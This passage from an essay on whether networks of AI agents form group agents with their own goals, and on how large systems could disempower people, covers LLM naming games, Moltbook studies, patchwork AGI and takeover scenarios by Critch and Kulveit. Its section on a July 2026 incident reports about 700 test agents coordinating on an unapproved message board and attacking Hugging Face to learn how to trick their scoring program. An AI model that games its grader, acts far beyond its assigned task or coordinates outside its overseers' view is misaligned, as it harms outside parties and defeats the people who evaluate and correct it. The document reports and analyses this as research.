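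Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge among unbiased agents. The agents were unbiased before their first game, but an experimenter could give a single agent an invented record of two failed games and find the same preference for M without any group. The bias was already in the model, and a test on agents with no memory could not detect it. Its most likely source is therefore shared training. The team found a similar bias in a version of Llama 3.1 that had been through only the first stage of training, so later fine-tuning is not needed to produce it.

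The effect also varies. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob", but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 27 percent of the time. Groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. Still, the experiment is good evidence that checking agents one at a time can miss what a thousand copies will do together.

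### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, the team added committed agents that always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that made the whole group switch.

| Model | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
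| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

In a similar experiment with human players, a minority of about 25 percent was enough. The range for AI agents is far wider, though the Llama 3 groups were larger than the others and had shorter memories, so the models are not strictly comparable. Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q drifted to M without any committed agents.

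A group that returns to M after a disturbance has a goal in the thin, feedback sense, but it behaves more like a marble in a bowl than like an ant colony because it has only one way of responding. Nobody has swapped the agents partway through a game, but the results suggest that the convention should survive if agents are replaced one at a time, because each newcomer would fail to match its partners and then copy them. If fresh copies of Llama 3.1 replaced the whole group at once, they would probably settle on M again, because the preference comes with the model. A different model might well settle on another letter, since the favourite letters in the ten-letter game varied from model to model.

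### The July 2026 incident

The agents in the naming game could only pick letters. In July 2026, a much larger group of more capable agents developed a common project during a test at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

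OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks to measure their hacking skills and intended each agent to work alone. A flaw in the test made some of the tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, began to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

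The agents seem to have wanted a passing mark. They were looking for a general way to trick the program that scored the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. They also shared the false belief that the program would check how each of them had arrived at its answer. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but said they were joining because it would help the common research and because the other agents were peers.

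The work was quite well organised. The agent that started the board passed its research on to a second agent, which had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents adopted standard words for claiming a job, pausing it or vetoing it, though they also duplicated work and got into conflicts.

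Some agents took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers among agents with little budget left. One recruiter reminded an agent that it had no score to lose, because it had already seen something that they all thought would disqualify it. Such agents sacrificed little, like an infected ant pupa that signals to the workers.

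For a few days this group probably came closer to List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent than the delivery network does. It had shared records, a common objective and ways of dividing up the work. It was also flexible, since hundreds of agents left other projects within hours when the attack on Hugging Face began to look promising. No person had told the agents to organize this way or to switch projects.

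It is much less clear that the goal belonged to the group. Each agent already had a reason to want a passing mark, because OpenAI had given it a test to pass. The best evidence for a group goal is that the volunteers kept working on the common project after giving up on their own tasks. But a habit of helping other agents would explain that too, and there are signs that the habit came from training. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single internal model, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. According to a summary that Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, published under the same title, OpenAI has said that agents were already using unapproved message boards during training in May. Unfortunately, OpenAI withheld the details of the internal model's training that one would most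 want to know.

The project survived some changes of membership. It continued after the hand-over between the first two agents, and new agents that arrived on 10 and 11 July soon joined in. But the newcomers came from the same test, so they would have wanted the same thing without any influence from the group. Activity dropped sharply after 12 July, when many agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators of the attack. By then the agents had learned little of use about the scoring program from the attack, so it's hard to know whether activity dropped because the group had lost its leaders or because its plan had failed. A better test would be to add agents from a different developer that had no impossible task, and see whether they joined the project.

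METR urges caution about the details because the records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The account may therefore exaggerate how well the group coordinated. There is stronger evidence for a new collective ability than for a new collective goal, because some of the experiments required one agent to end its run while others collected the results, which no agent could have done alone.

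In this incident, the agents' goal overrode the interests of two companies for several days. But the people at those companies were outsiders, and the group had no human members.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, opened in January 2026, and about 2.6 million agents had registered within weeks. If large numbers of agents in contact with each other tended to develop common aims, many such aims should have appeared there. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) measured whether the agents influenced each other. They compared the wording and meaning of posts from day to day, and checked whether agents changed what they wrote after getting votes and comments or talking to other agents.

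There was almost no sign that the agents influenced one another. They behaved much the same whatever response they got, and what they wrote about seemed to depend on their underlying model or the prompt that had set them up. No agent remained influential for long. When agents named supposedly important figures on the site, they often made up the references. The average content of the posts hardly changed from day to day, but individual posts differed widely, and an average over thousands of unrelated posts would be stable even if the group had no common direction.

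Other studies mostly agree. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found talk of governments and religions on the site but only shallow interaction behind it, and that Williams and Ferdinand found agents replying to each other far less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites two studies that found similarities with human communities, such as a small share of posts getting most of the attention, and another in which the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a few posts can attract nearly all the votes without the agents sharing an aim.

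It is also uncertain how much of Moltbook was the agents' own work. Li and colleagues treat it as a society without human participants, but the security company Wiz titled its report on the site "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control" (cited in *Form Without Function*, 2026). If people dictated many of the posts, neither a post about founding a religion nor the lack of mutual influence is much evidence of what agents do when left alone.

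The agents on Moltbook had no common task, and little depended on whether they agreed. The agents in the naming game gained points by matching each other. Those in the July incident shared a problem, and most of them ran on the same model. These cases suggest that contact alone does little to produce common aims, and that agents also need a common incentive. But there are only three cases, and the July agents were probably more capable than most of those on Moltbook.

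### General intelligence from many linked agents

Future networks may give agents many more reasons to work together. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. They suggest that a network of narrower agents might reach this level before any single model does, a possibility they call "patchwork AGI". Most safety research assumes that a single model will get there first.

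One example is a financial report that no single agent in the network can produce. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second finds company filings and market news, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. A network with enough agents and enough kinds of skill might be able to do almost anything, particularly as developers adopt standard ways for agents to find and instruct each other.

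Tomašev and colleagues forecast that a network of AI agents will be able to do everything before any single model can. Their argument is mainly economic. The most powerful models cost too much to use for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper, specialised agents and software that sends each job to the right one. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents can coordinate better than people, partly because the agents may be copies of one model. These two points partly conflict, since specialists from many companies will have less in common than copies do. They say the forecast concerns future networks, not present ones.

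The financial report is evidence of a new ability but not of a new goal, because the client wanted the report. Tomašev and colleagues cite List and Pettit for the idea that a group of agents might have goals its members lack, but their own argument is about the abilities networks could have. Hammond and colleagues describe one way such a goal might arise. If agents come to rely on each other to finish their tasks, keeping the group running becomes useful to all of them, and the group may start to act as if it aimed at its own survival. The July hand-over between agents is at most a hint of this, since both had the same task to finish.

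Tomašev and colleagues would identify a patchwork AGI by looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members could solve, across a wide range of subjects, and for clusters of agents that stay closely connected. These signs would show what the network can do, but testing whether it had goals of its own would require something like replacing its members and changing the obstacle it faces.

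They also expect that such a network might include people, who could do narrow expert jobs or manual work while the agents decided the network's purpose. Drivers in the delivery network already do the manual work, but the retailers still set the 24-hour target. If the retailers left that decision to the agents too, the drivers would be working towards an objective that no person had chosen. They might not notice, because they would still be carrying parcels to people's doors.

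## The argument that a large system would treat people as means

If software agents chose the delivery network's objective, no person would be weighing the drivers' interests against it. The drivers might still expect decent treatment, because the network couldn't deliver parcels without them. An argument with four premises suggests that this protection is real but may not last:

1. Systems that secure what they need to keep running outlast systems that don't.
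2. Large human-built systems need certain functions that people now perform.
3. The systems that last therefore keep people for those functions, and shape them to perform the functions well.
4. When something else can perform a function more cheaply, the reason to keep people for it lapses.

If the premises are true, people in a lasting system can expect to be treated as means. Using someone as a means is not wrong in itself, and Immanuel Kant objected only to treating a person merely as a means. A passenger uses a bus driver to get home, but most passengers also accept that the driver may refuse to cross a flooded bridge. In the system the argument describes, the refusal would count only as a delay.

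A large system could treat people as means without anyone in it wishing them harm or even noticing the pattern. Suppose drivers are scarce, and haulage firms that pay for physiotherapy keep their drivers while other firms lose theirs, and then lose their contracts. Within a few years nearly every surviving firm pays for physiotherapy. Later there are plenty of applicants, so firms that drop the benefit can bid lower, and it disappears.

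The argument also tacitly assumes that only their usefulness protects people. Laws, votes and an owner's conscience can protect them too, and most of the good replies start from this point.

### Marx, Wiener and Mumford

In the *Grundrisse*, written in the 1850s, Karl Marx described the factory as an automatic system with "mechanical and intellectual organs", in which the workers are merely "conscious linkages". He thought the unity of the work lay in the machinery, which confronts each worker as "a mighty organism". He also anticipated the premise about cheaper substitutes, arguing that the division of labour makes each worker's operations more and more mechanical, until "a mechanism can step into their places". Shaping people for a function can therefore make them replaceable. For example, a driver who once planned her own round now follows a list of stops from the routing program, and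 a machine can follow the same list.

Marx thought workers were ruled by capital, which belongs to people, and not by machinery with interests of its own. He expected production to depend more on science than on hours of work, with the human being becoming its "watchman and regulator", and concluded that capital "works towards its own dissolution". *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces his hope to the British campaigns for mass education in the 1820s, and *Marx against Marx* says the whole passage doesn't fit the main line of his thought. Production has since become far more scientific, but capitalism has survived. People also may not keep the role of watchman, since software can monitor machines too.

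In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, whose wartime work on feedback led to the idea of a goal like a thermostat's, warned about organisations that use people as cogs and levers. He argued that it matters little that the cogs are flesh and blood. He thought an ant-like society would waste human beings because people, unlike ants, can keep learning all their lives. He also compared the economic effects of automatic machines to those of slave labour, and said that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. This adds a stage to the argument, in which people may keep their jobs for a while by accepting less pay.

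Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, thought the first great machine consisted almost entirely of people. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967–70), he described how Egyptian kings assembled labourers, overseers and scribes into a "megamachine" that built the pyramids. Each person had a narrow task and took orders from above. Mumford thought modern megamachines hold their members with a bribe, offering comfort and abundance to those who ask for nothing the system doesn't supply. He would probably have seen the fresh winter fruit that Stock admired as part of the bribe. Good treatment doesn't refute the argument, because a system that needs healthy, willing people will tend to provide for them. But the Egyptian case is weak evidence about systems that nobody directs, because kings directed the megamachine to build the pyramids they wanted.

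### Haff's six rules

The geologist Peter Haff described a megamachine without a king. He called it the technosphere, meaning large-scale technology together with the people who are part of it. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, argued that it runs partly under its own dynamics, and summed these up in six rules:

1. Inaccessibility. Large components of the technosphere can't directly influence their human parts. A road network affects a driver only through smaller things, such as a traffic light or a phone.
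2. Impotence. Most people can't significantly influence large technological systems. If one driver stays at home, parcel traffic hardly changes.
3. Control. A person can't control a system that can behave in more ways than the person can. A dispatcher with ten possible instructions can't deal with a thousand kinds of breakdown.
4. Reciprocity. People can interact directly only with things of roughly their own size. A driver can argue with a manager, but not with the network.
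5. Performance. Most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running.
6. Provision. The technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and do that work.

The rules of performance and provision largely overlap with the second and third premises. On his blog, Haff (2018) introduced the rule of provision by asking why the parts of a system should cooperate. The "must" in the rule means that a technosphere that starved its people would lose the work they do. It doesn't express a promise or a duty. The rule offers limited reassurance, because it covers only "most" people and depends on the rule of performance. If most people had no work left to do for the technosphere, Haff's reason for expecting provision would no longer apply.

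The rule of impotence is true of individuals but not always of groups. For example, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments made a worldwide industry almost completely stop producing the main ozone-destroying refrigerants by 2010. The rule of control is too strong if it means that people can't set limits. A speed limiter, for instance, stops a van from going dangerously fast without anyone having to predict where the van will go.

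Gaian Systems, a website about the Gaia hypothesis, complains that Haff champions the technosphere's interests, and holds that a "humane technosphere" is conceivable. This seems an unfair reading of the six rules, since describing what a system needs is not the same as recommending that people supply it. But the word "must" makes it easy to mistake the description for a recommendation.

### Critch's production web

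Haff's technosphere still depends on people, but *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells stories about a system that stops depending on them. Humanity dies out, though no single person or machine causes it.

The best-known story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software turns out to be able to do nearly all of the managers' work, and companies that hand this work over to it grow faster than those that don't. Automated companies in mining, construction and electricity start trading mostly with each other, because they can agree on deals faster than people can. Together with highly automated factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. By the time people realise that these companies are not serving them, the web's facilities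 are well defended and supply many basic needs, so nobody can safely shut them down. As the companies keep producing, they gradually use up or spoil things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In another version, software replaces engineers before managers, and the result is the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which leads to roughly the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. Here the process is competitive pressure to produce. The icy evening is a small example, because replacing any one haulage firm with a kinder one wouldn't have kept the vans off the road.

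One objection is that a fully automated company could still serve its shareholders. If it is as efficient as its competitors, it seems to have no reason to use its resources against its owners' interests. But a company that pays its shareholders may be outgrown by one that doesn't. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size and both earn 10 percent a year. The first pays out 4 points of that for its shareholders to live on and reinvests 6, while the second reinvests everything. After 50 years the first company is 18 times its original size and the second is 117 times, so the first company's share of their combined size has fallen from 50 percent to about 14.

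Its shareholders have still become much richer. They are worse off only if the second company can outbid them for things whose supply is fixed, such as land, or can change the laws that protect their property. So the story depends heavily on whether property rights and environmental law survive, which competition alone doesn't determine.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They claim that people could lose control of society without any AI trying to take it. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because these systems have needed human work and participation. If machines become better and cheaper than people at almost everything, that need weakens, and people's votes and purchases may lose much of their influence.

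In the economy, AI first replaces workers and then takes over management and investment. Wages shrink as a share of income, and so does spending by ordinary people. Companies then make more of what other companies and AI systems order, and less of what people want. This can happen without any company deciding to neglect people, because each is making what its customers order.

Culture changes because ideas no longer need human minds to spread. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it normally runs out of believers, but it could keep circulating if AI systems write, select and pass on most stories and arguments. AI companions could also become more attentive than any friend, and people might come to accept arrangements they would once have resisted.

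States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given citizens bargaining power. A state that taxes AI companies and uses machines for policing and paperwork could manage without much of its citizens' cooperation. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. His explanation has some merit, but it fits India poorly, since India introduced universal suffrage in 1950, when fewer than one in five of its people could read.

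The three processes also reinforce each other. Rich companies can pay for lobbying and persuasive media, the media can make people less willing to object, and a state that depends on the companies' taxes has less reason to restrain them.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to countries that live on oil revenue, including Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It goes too far in claiming that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman give their citizens free health care and many public jobs, but very little say in government. They are better evidence for a different worry, that people could live comfortably on terms they can't change. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a state's source of income evidently matters less when strong institutions are there first.

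### Capital, advice and conflict

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) replies directly to the economic part of the argument. It accepts that people would stop earning wages but finds the case for economic disempowerment unconvincing, because a small fraction of people would still own capital and receive large incomes from it. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. A driver without savings would still lose out, but to other people rather than to a system with goals of its own.

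Another reply is that owners and voters with capable, loyal AI advisers would ask where things were heading, hear the warning and change course. Good advice would help with mistakes, but it would help less in cases like that of the two retailers, who would both prefer 48-hour delivery but don't dare to switch first. An honest adviser could still recommend that each retailer keep to 24 hours, unless it could also help them make a binding agreement.

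Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues include positive feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely, but none of the negative feedback that would slow the process. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, form coalitions and fight. They may do so before the technology arrives, much as rumours of failure can cause a run on a sound bank.

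History supports Jedlička's view that people would be likely to resist. British factory workers campaigned for years for shorter hours, and in 1847 Parliament limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours. But those workers could stop the mills by walking out, whereas drivers' strikes have less effect as machines get better at driving. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed if it comes early. Jedlička's point makes it less plausible that people would lose power without resisting, but it doesn't show which side would win.

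Ownership by people might also be enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies run by AI systems but owned by people, and considers the objection that such companies would hasten human disempowerment. It replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that an owner won't readily let an AI spend the company's assets on the AI's own aims. It suggests political remedies for other kinds of disempowerment. This is reasonable, but it relies heavily on politics, where Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence.

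Some losses of influence are also reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Depending on machines or temporarily handing them a task does not qualify. By this standard, the drivers are not permanently disempowered as long as a legislature can still cap their hours.

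### When 1,000 jobs become 100

The premise about cheaper substitutes can be examined with an invented example in which each of the delivery network's 1,000 workers costs €40,000 a year and the cost of using machines falls by 20 percent a year.

| Work | Jobs | Parcels a year | Cost per parcel with a person | Cost per parcel with a machine today | Year when the machine becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
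| Sorting | 300 | 15 million | €0.80 | €1.20 | 2 |
| Delivery to houses | 400 | 10 million | €1.60 | €2.80 | 3 |
| Delivery to flats | 200 | 4 million | €2.00 | €5.00 | 5 |
| Difficult deliveries, such as insulin for a patient who can't reach the door | 100 | 1 million | €4.00 | €20.00 | 8 |

Today a person is cheaper than a machine at every task, so all 1,000 jobs are safe. The number falls to 700 in year 2, 300 in year 3 and 100 in year 5. The last drop comes when machine costs have fallen by 60 percent, which cuts the machine's cost of delivering to a flat from €5.00 to €2.00, the same as a person's. If machine costs fell by only 10 percent a year, this would take nine years instead of five.

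The number of jobs can change suddenly even when costs change smoothly. Between years 4 and 5, the machine's cost for a flat falls from €2.05 to €1.64, and this 41-cent drop eliminates 200 jobs. Drivers who looked only at job numbers in year 4 would see no sign of the coming losses.

The drivers' situation illustrates Wiener's point about competing with slave labour. They could keep the work in year 5 by accepting an 18 percent pay cut, which would match the machine's €1.64. By year 8 they would need to take a 58 percent cut.

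Real firms would also count the costs of buying the machines and of the machines' mistakes, which would delay the change. Cheaper delivery might also increase demand. If the number of parcels doubled, the 100 remaining jobs would become 200.

### Owners, voters and customers

Suppose the 1,000 workers own the network in equal shares. In year 5, replacing the 200 people who deliver to flats would save about €1.45 million a year, or €1,450 per owner, but those 200 would lose their €40,000 jobs. If they could earn €36,000 elsewhere, together they would lose €800,000, so the owners could compensate them in full and still have money left. If they could earn only €30,000, the loss would be €2 million, and the workers as a group would do better to keep the jobs.

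Outside owners gain from automating if the machine is cheaper than a driver's wage, but worker-owners who count each other's losses should automate only if it is cheaper than what the driver could earn elsewhere. In year 5 the machine does one driver's work for about €32,800 a year, so displaced drivers would need to be able to earn more than that. Ownership therefore affects whether to automate, as well as who receives the savings. Worker-owners still face competition, though, and a rival that automates sooner can offer retailers a lower price.

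As voters, the workers could press for a tax of €0.40 per parcel on machine deliveries. This would raise the machine's cost for a flat to €2.04 in year 5, just enough to save the jobs. A year later the cost including tax would fall to €1.71, and the jobs would be lost. The tax would then raise €1.6 million a year from deliveries to flats, or €8,000 for each of the 200 former workers. It would therefore be much more useful for raising income than for preserving jobs. *Position* proposes a similar tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to do so.

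Votes also matter because companies depend on legal recognition to exist, and on courts to own vans and enforce contracts. This legal authority comes from people, and machines cannot replace it just by getting cheaper. However, a thousand workers are a tiny part of a region's electorate, so their votes protect them only if many others face the same threat or sympathise with them.

The workers have almost no power over the network as customers. If the 900 who lose their jobs each used to order 50 parcels a year and now order none, the network loses 45,000 parcels out of 15 million, or 0.3 percent. If every employer in the region replaced workers too, sales would collapse, but each employer would keep all of its own savings and bear only a small part of the lost demand. Needing customers therefore doesn't stop any one firm from replacing its staff. It does give businesses as a group a reason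 to accept taxes and benefits that keep people spending, at least until the businesses mostly sell to each other, as in the production web.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Evidence up to the summer of 2026 doesn't show machines replacing people across the economy, though there are signs that some employers need fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses payroll records covering millions of American workers. Its latest version, which they summarised in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), found no widespread job loss. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

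The 19 percent is the gap between two groups, not the share of jobs lost. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. If each group started with 100 jobs, the more exposed group would end with 89 and the other with 110, and 89 is about 19 percent less than 110.

Two details fit the argument well. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI helps workers do their tasks. The declines have also come mainly from reduced hiring rather than more departures. A system can stop keeping people for a function without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave.

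Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these patterns are descriptive and don't prove that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before AI tools were widely used. In KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming also doubts that AI is to blame, and the article mentions remote work as another possible explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after controlling for exposure to remote work.

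*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found much less to worry about among this year's graduates. Fairlie and Wu used a monthly government survey to look at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. Unemployment always rises when students graduate, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, gives the rate they found as 7.3 percent, higher than the previous summer but within the normal range. It didn't rise significantly compared with the rate for older graduates or for young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

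The two studies can both be right. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst and takes a job in a hotel counts as employed in the survey, but the payroll records still show one fewer analyst. The survey also includes a limited number of recent graduates, so it could miss a modest increase. Together the studies are weak evidence that replacement has begun at the entry level and fairly strong evidence against a large, general loss of work by mid-2026.

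### Competition among a few giants

The premise that some systems outlast others applies well to haulage firms. If 50 of 1,000 firms close each year, differences in how they treat drivers have many chances to affect which ones survive. The premise applies poorly to global systems. If there were only four, and one failed every 25 years, there would be four failures in a century, and luck could easily explain all of them. Very large systems also survive mistakes that would destroy small ones, as several banks did in 2008 when governments rescued them.

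But something like selection can happen inside a giant system even without competition from other giants. The agents in the delivery network could try 1,000 versions of the bonus scheme in a month and keep whichever one fills the most shifts. That version might make it harder for drivers to refuse work, even if nobody intended this and no firm went bankrupt. This kind of selection is fast and acts directly on how people behave. Managers can also copy a successful competitor without waiting for the unsuccessful ones to fail. Firms that copied themselves, as in Rainey's scenario, would add to the pressure, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

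This makes the argument stronger for particular practices than for whole systems. There is good reason to expect that bonus schemes, rankings and training programmes that get work out of people cheaply will spread, but much less reason to expect that a global network will be well adapted to its own survival.

### Shaping people without harming them

Systems also shape people in ways that benefit the people themselves. Governments paid for schools partly because employers and states wanted workers who could read instructions. People who were taught to read for factory work could also use the skill for their own purposes, such as reading novels, contracts and union leaflets.

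A haulage firm can shape its drivers in good and bad ways. If it teaches them first aid, they can use that at home and in their next job. If it instead uses rankings to train them to accept every shift, they learn a habit that helps the network but may leave them with less sleep and fewer free evenings. Both kinds of training fit the premise equally well, so it doesn't establish whether people will be better or worse off.

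The argument suggests that training is more likely to harm people if it is useless elsewhere, if they can't refuse it, and if they bear the cost when their role ends. A driver who spent ten years learning the back roads would be in that position if the routing program came to include them, because nobody would pay her for knowing them any more.

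## Whether members gain or lose as the whole grows stronger

A firm can teach its drivers first aid or train them to accept every shift, and a more powerful system could do more of either. Heylighen expects people mostly to benefit. In *The Global Superorganism*, he argues that a superorganism works best when its members are free and different from each other, so people should become freer as society comes to resemble one. Because his argument is about how control works, it would apply even if nobody in charge cared about freedom.

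### Heylighen's case for freedom

Heylighen starts with trends he thought were already visible in 2007. As work becomes more specialised, people have more kinds of job to choose from. Cheap transport and communication make it easier for them to travel, speak and buy what they like. And as people get better at handling their own work, managers need to watch them less.

One of Heylighen's examples is a hospital that employs its own cleaners. The managers specialise in curing patients and would waste time deciding how to mop a floor. They only need to know whether the rooms are clean, so they can hand the job to an outside firm that also cleans for other hospitals. Heylighen calls this functional autonomy, meaning that the whole checks whether a part does its job and leaves the method to the part. He adds the systems theorist Arvid Aulin's principle that the better the parts regulate themselves,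 the fewer layers of management the whole needs.

A closely integrated society also needs rules, but Heylighen argues that a good rule can give people more freedom than it takes away. Drivers give up the choice of which side of the road to use, for example, and can then cross the country quickly and safely. He expects the tighter constraints to fall mainly on dictators and robber barons, because it is hard for any organisation to dominate others it depends on.

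He denies that Stalin's Soviet Union was the kind of system he has in mind. Its planners sent orders down with little regard for their effects and could never work out how many shoes people needed. In his view, it lacked feedback, the most important part of any control system. He also rejects the idea of a human anthill in which everybody thinks and acts the same. He points out that even an ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants stray from the trail.

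### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Heylighen's theoretical support comes from a law that the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It applies to regulators such as thermostats, which keep something within limits despite disturbances. The law sets a limit on what a regulator can achieve with a given range of responses:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

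H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With n equally likely possibilities, H is log₂ n bits, so two possibilities give one bit, four give two and eight give three.

Suppose that every day something delays the delivery network's parcels by a whole number of hours from one to eight, and that all eight delays are equally likely. That is three bits of disturbance. The dispatcher has two possible responses, or one bit. She can do nothing, or she can send extra vans, which saves four hours. Her best policy is to send the vans whenever the delay would be five hours or more. Delays of five to eight hours then become delays of one to four hours, and the shorter delays stay as they are. Four equally likely outcomes remain, which is two bits and the lowest figure the law allows (3 − 1 = 2). With more responses she could do better:

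| Responses available | Hours each response saves | Delays that remain | Entropy of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 8 hours | 3 bits |
| 2 | 0 or 4 | 1 to 4 hours | 2 bits |
| 4 | 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 1 or 2 hours | 1 bit |
| 8 | 0 to 7 | 1 hour | 0 bits |

The proof is short when the disturbances are equally likely. Ashby assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. Each outcome can therefore arise from at most one disturbance per response. With two responses, at most two of the eight disturbances can lead to the same outcome, so there must be at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes.

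Ashby's fuller version has an extra term for responses that don't match the disturbance:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) + H(responses, given the disturbance) − H(responses)

If the dispatcher decides by coin toss whether to send the vans, someone who knows the delay still can't predict what she will do. The extra term is then one bit, which cancels the benefit of having two responses and returns the minimum to three bits. The actual figure would be 3.5 bits, because some parcels would now arrive early. This is worse than doing nothing, so variety helps only if the responses fit the circumstances.

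In Heylighen's argument, the disturbances are whatever threatens global society, and its members' decisions supply many of the responses. The more kinds of decisions they can make, the better society should cope. In *The superorganism*, a shorter version he wrote in 2000 for the cybernetics website Principia Cybernetica, he concluded that society can get the variety it needs only by "stimulating individuals to develop themselves freely".

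### What the law leaves open

The word "only" is too strong, because the responses don't have to come from people. Ashby stressed that his law follows from how outcomes can be arranged in a table, not from the properties of matter. A routing program that can choose among a thousand plans counts as much as a workforce that can. Heylighen himself predicts in his article that machines will take over more and more tasks, including intellectual ones. He imagines robots filling containers with goods, and conveyor belts carrying them through tunnels to the customer's basement. That network would have no drivers, and it might respond to disturbances better than the present one.

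The law also doesn't support every kind of freedom. A driver who finds a way round a flooded road makes delivery times less variable, but if she stays at home for her daughter's birthday, she makes them more variable, so that choice is a disturbance to the network. A system that needs varied responses therefore benefits from letting people decide how to do their work, but not from letting them decide whether to do it. Functional autonomy has the same limit, because the hospital lets cleaners choose their mops but still requires clean rooms.

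A system can also get by with fewer responses if something absorbs the disturbances. Ashby contrasted the fencer, who has to parry every thrust, with the tortoise, whose shell blocks most blows. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, adds this buffering to the law as a constant K, which further lowers the minimum variety of outcomes. They give the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movements. A delivery network could absorb disturbances by keeping spare stock near its customers, or reduce them by hiring only drivers without children. Hiring that way would satisfy the law, but it would also make the workforce less varied.

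Heylighen expects supervision to decline, partly because it is expensive. But the cheap communication that makes it easier for people to speak and travel also makes it easier to watch them. In a 2004 paper, the economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard found that American truck drivers became less likely to own their trucks as trucking firms installed on-board computers, which record how a truck is driven. Drivers who own their trucks have a good reason to treat them gently, but firms had less need for that incentive once they could check how employees drove.

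The hospital example also has a weakness, because the autonomy goes to the cleaning firm and not necessarily to the cleaners. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder (2017) followed workers in Germany whose cleaning, catering, security and logistics jobs moved to outside contractors. Their wages fell roughly 10 to 15 percent relative to those of similar workers whose jobs stayed in-house.

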